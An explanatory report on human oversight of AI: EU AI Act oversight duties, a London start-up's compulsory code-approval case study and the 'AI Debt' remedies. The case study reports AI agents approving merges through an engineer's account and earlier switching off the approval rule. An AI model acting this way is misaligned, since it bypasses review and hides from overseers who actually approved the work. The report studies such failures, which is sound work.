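When a system identifies people from their faces or other physical traits, the law requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

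These rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, amended the act. Under the current *Article 113*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses on the act's own high-risk list and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as toys.

Article 14 mostly concerns what a person is able to do with the system, but it sets no minimum time per case or maximum number of cases. An employee who has eight hours to approve 200 recommendations about job applicants has 2.4 minutes for each, and may be unable to read the applications in that time even with good training, a clear display and a stop button. An employee who is aware of automation bias still has good reason to accept a wrong recommendation if overriding it earns no credit and every delay brings a complaint.

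Employers who use these systems have a separate duty under the European Commission's *Article 26* to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". A regulator could read "support" to include enough time, which would make the law much more useful against a capacity limit. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams at some firms point to an organisational chart and assume that this satisfies the duty.

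The act lets authorities fine companies, so employers have a motive to comply, but complying on paper is cheaper than checking properly. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily assess whether oversight is effective. Planting errors could help by showing whether overseers catch mistakes at their normal pace of work.

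### A firm that made approval compulsory

A required approval may prove little, as the experience of one London start-up shows. Bashi AI, which builds software for analysing loans, was preparing for a security audit when it began to require that someone other than the author approve every change to its main program. It enforced the rule without exceptions from 3 October 2026. In *Who Approved This?* (2026), Adam Manji, who leads the company's three-person engineering team, analysed 786 merged pull requests, comparing the period up to 27 September with the nearly three weeks that followed.

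| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| PRs on which a reviewer requested changes | 2.7% (12 of 442) | 5.2% (18 of 344) |
| Median time from opening to merge | 1.0 hours | 21.7 hours |
| PRs merged per week | 45.4 | 128.8 |

Reviewers objected about twice as often, but the numbers are so small that a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 15. The rule also raised the share of PRs with an independent approval at merge from 32% to about 95%, excluding PRs written by simple update bots. Approvals therefore roughly tripled while objections only about doubled, perhaps because the team had already been reviewing the changes that worried it most.

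Most of the delay may have other causes. In the same weeks, the firm began merging changes one at a time, reorganised its automatic tests and worked through a backlog that included 174 merges in one week. Manji therefore treats the longer times only as context. The data can't show how much the rule slowed the team or whether it prevented any errors.

The approvals are more worrying. Under full enforcement, all 263 merges into the main program had a valid approval and had passed the required test. But for 71 of them, or 27%, the only valid approval was one that an AI agent had submitted through Manji's account. Manji had made some of those decisions and left others to the agents, and kept no record of which were which. Earlier, while the team was introducing the rule, agents had used the same account to switch it off for individual merges.

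The two engineers also used AI. One said that agents read the code and drafted the reviews, and that the engineer then checked the findings and decided whether to post them. One afternoon, an engineer approved eight related PRs within ten minutes, each with a written review of 459 to 870 characters. A written comment is therefore becoming weaker evidence that a person has read the code, just as polish became weaker evidence of effort in reports.

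Compulsory approval didn't give reviewers time to look for faults or reward them for finding any. An engineer with more than twice as many merges per week had good reason to let an agent read the changes. That may have been sensible, because both engineers found review most useful when they tested a change against something outside the code, such as real data. One ran a test five times and it failed three times, although the automatic system had passed it. Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and counting only people's approvals. This would show who approved a change, but a person could still approve it without reading it.

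### The "AI Debt" proposals

*AI Debt* (2026) takes its name from technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that save time now but require repairs later. AI debt is the work of repairing output that people produced faster than they validated it, and this work often falls on someone else. The paper proposes seven measures, mostly adapted from software teams. The table gives each measure's usual meaning and the limit it would ease.

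| Proposal | How it would work | Limit it eases |
|---|---|---|
| Debt register | List output that nobody has fully checked | Capacity: information |
| Definition of done | Count work as finished only after specified checks | Incentive |
| Review gate | Block work until someone approves it | Neither, by itself |
| Automated citation tests | Let software look up sources | Capacity |
| Amortisation sprint | Set aside time to repair old output | Capacity: time |
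| Receiver-side rights | Let recipients send back unchecked work | Incentive for the sender |
| Accountability allocation | Name who answers for errors | Incentive |

Automated citation tests have the best evidence. The system Liu and colleagues tested found 82.8% of planted errors overall and 84% of passages that misrepresented a real case. Because it missed the rest, a person still has to read the important sources. Based on Bashi AI's experience, review gates look like the weakest remedy unless the employer also gives reviewers time and finds out what they read.

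A register relies on people to report their own unchecked work. Few will do so if a manager can use the list against them, so a register works poorly alongside strict personal liability. Repair time helps overloaded recipients, but if the company pays for it from a common budget, senders have even less reason to check. Charging the time to the sender's team would avoid this.

The right to send work back is the most promising incentive measure because it returns the repair work to the sender, who could have avoided it, and needs no formal penalty. Suppose a sender would need 30 minutes to check a report, and the recipient can see in two minutes that nobody has. By sending it back, the recipient spends two minutes on it instead of an hour repairing it. But a junior employee may not dare to return a director's report, and a sender who doesn't understand the subject will only ask the AI for another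 version. The right also covers only faults that the recipient can spot quickly, so a polished report with one wrong figure would still get through.
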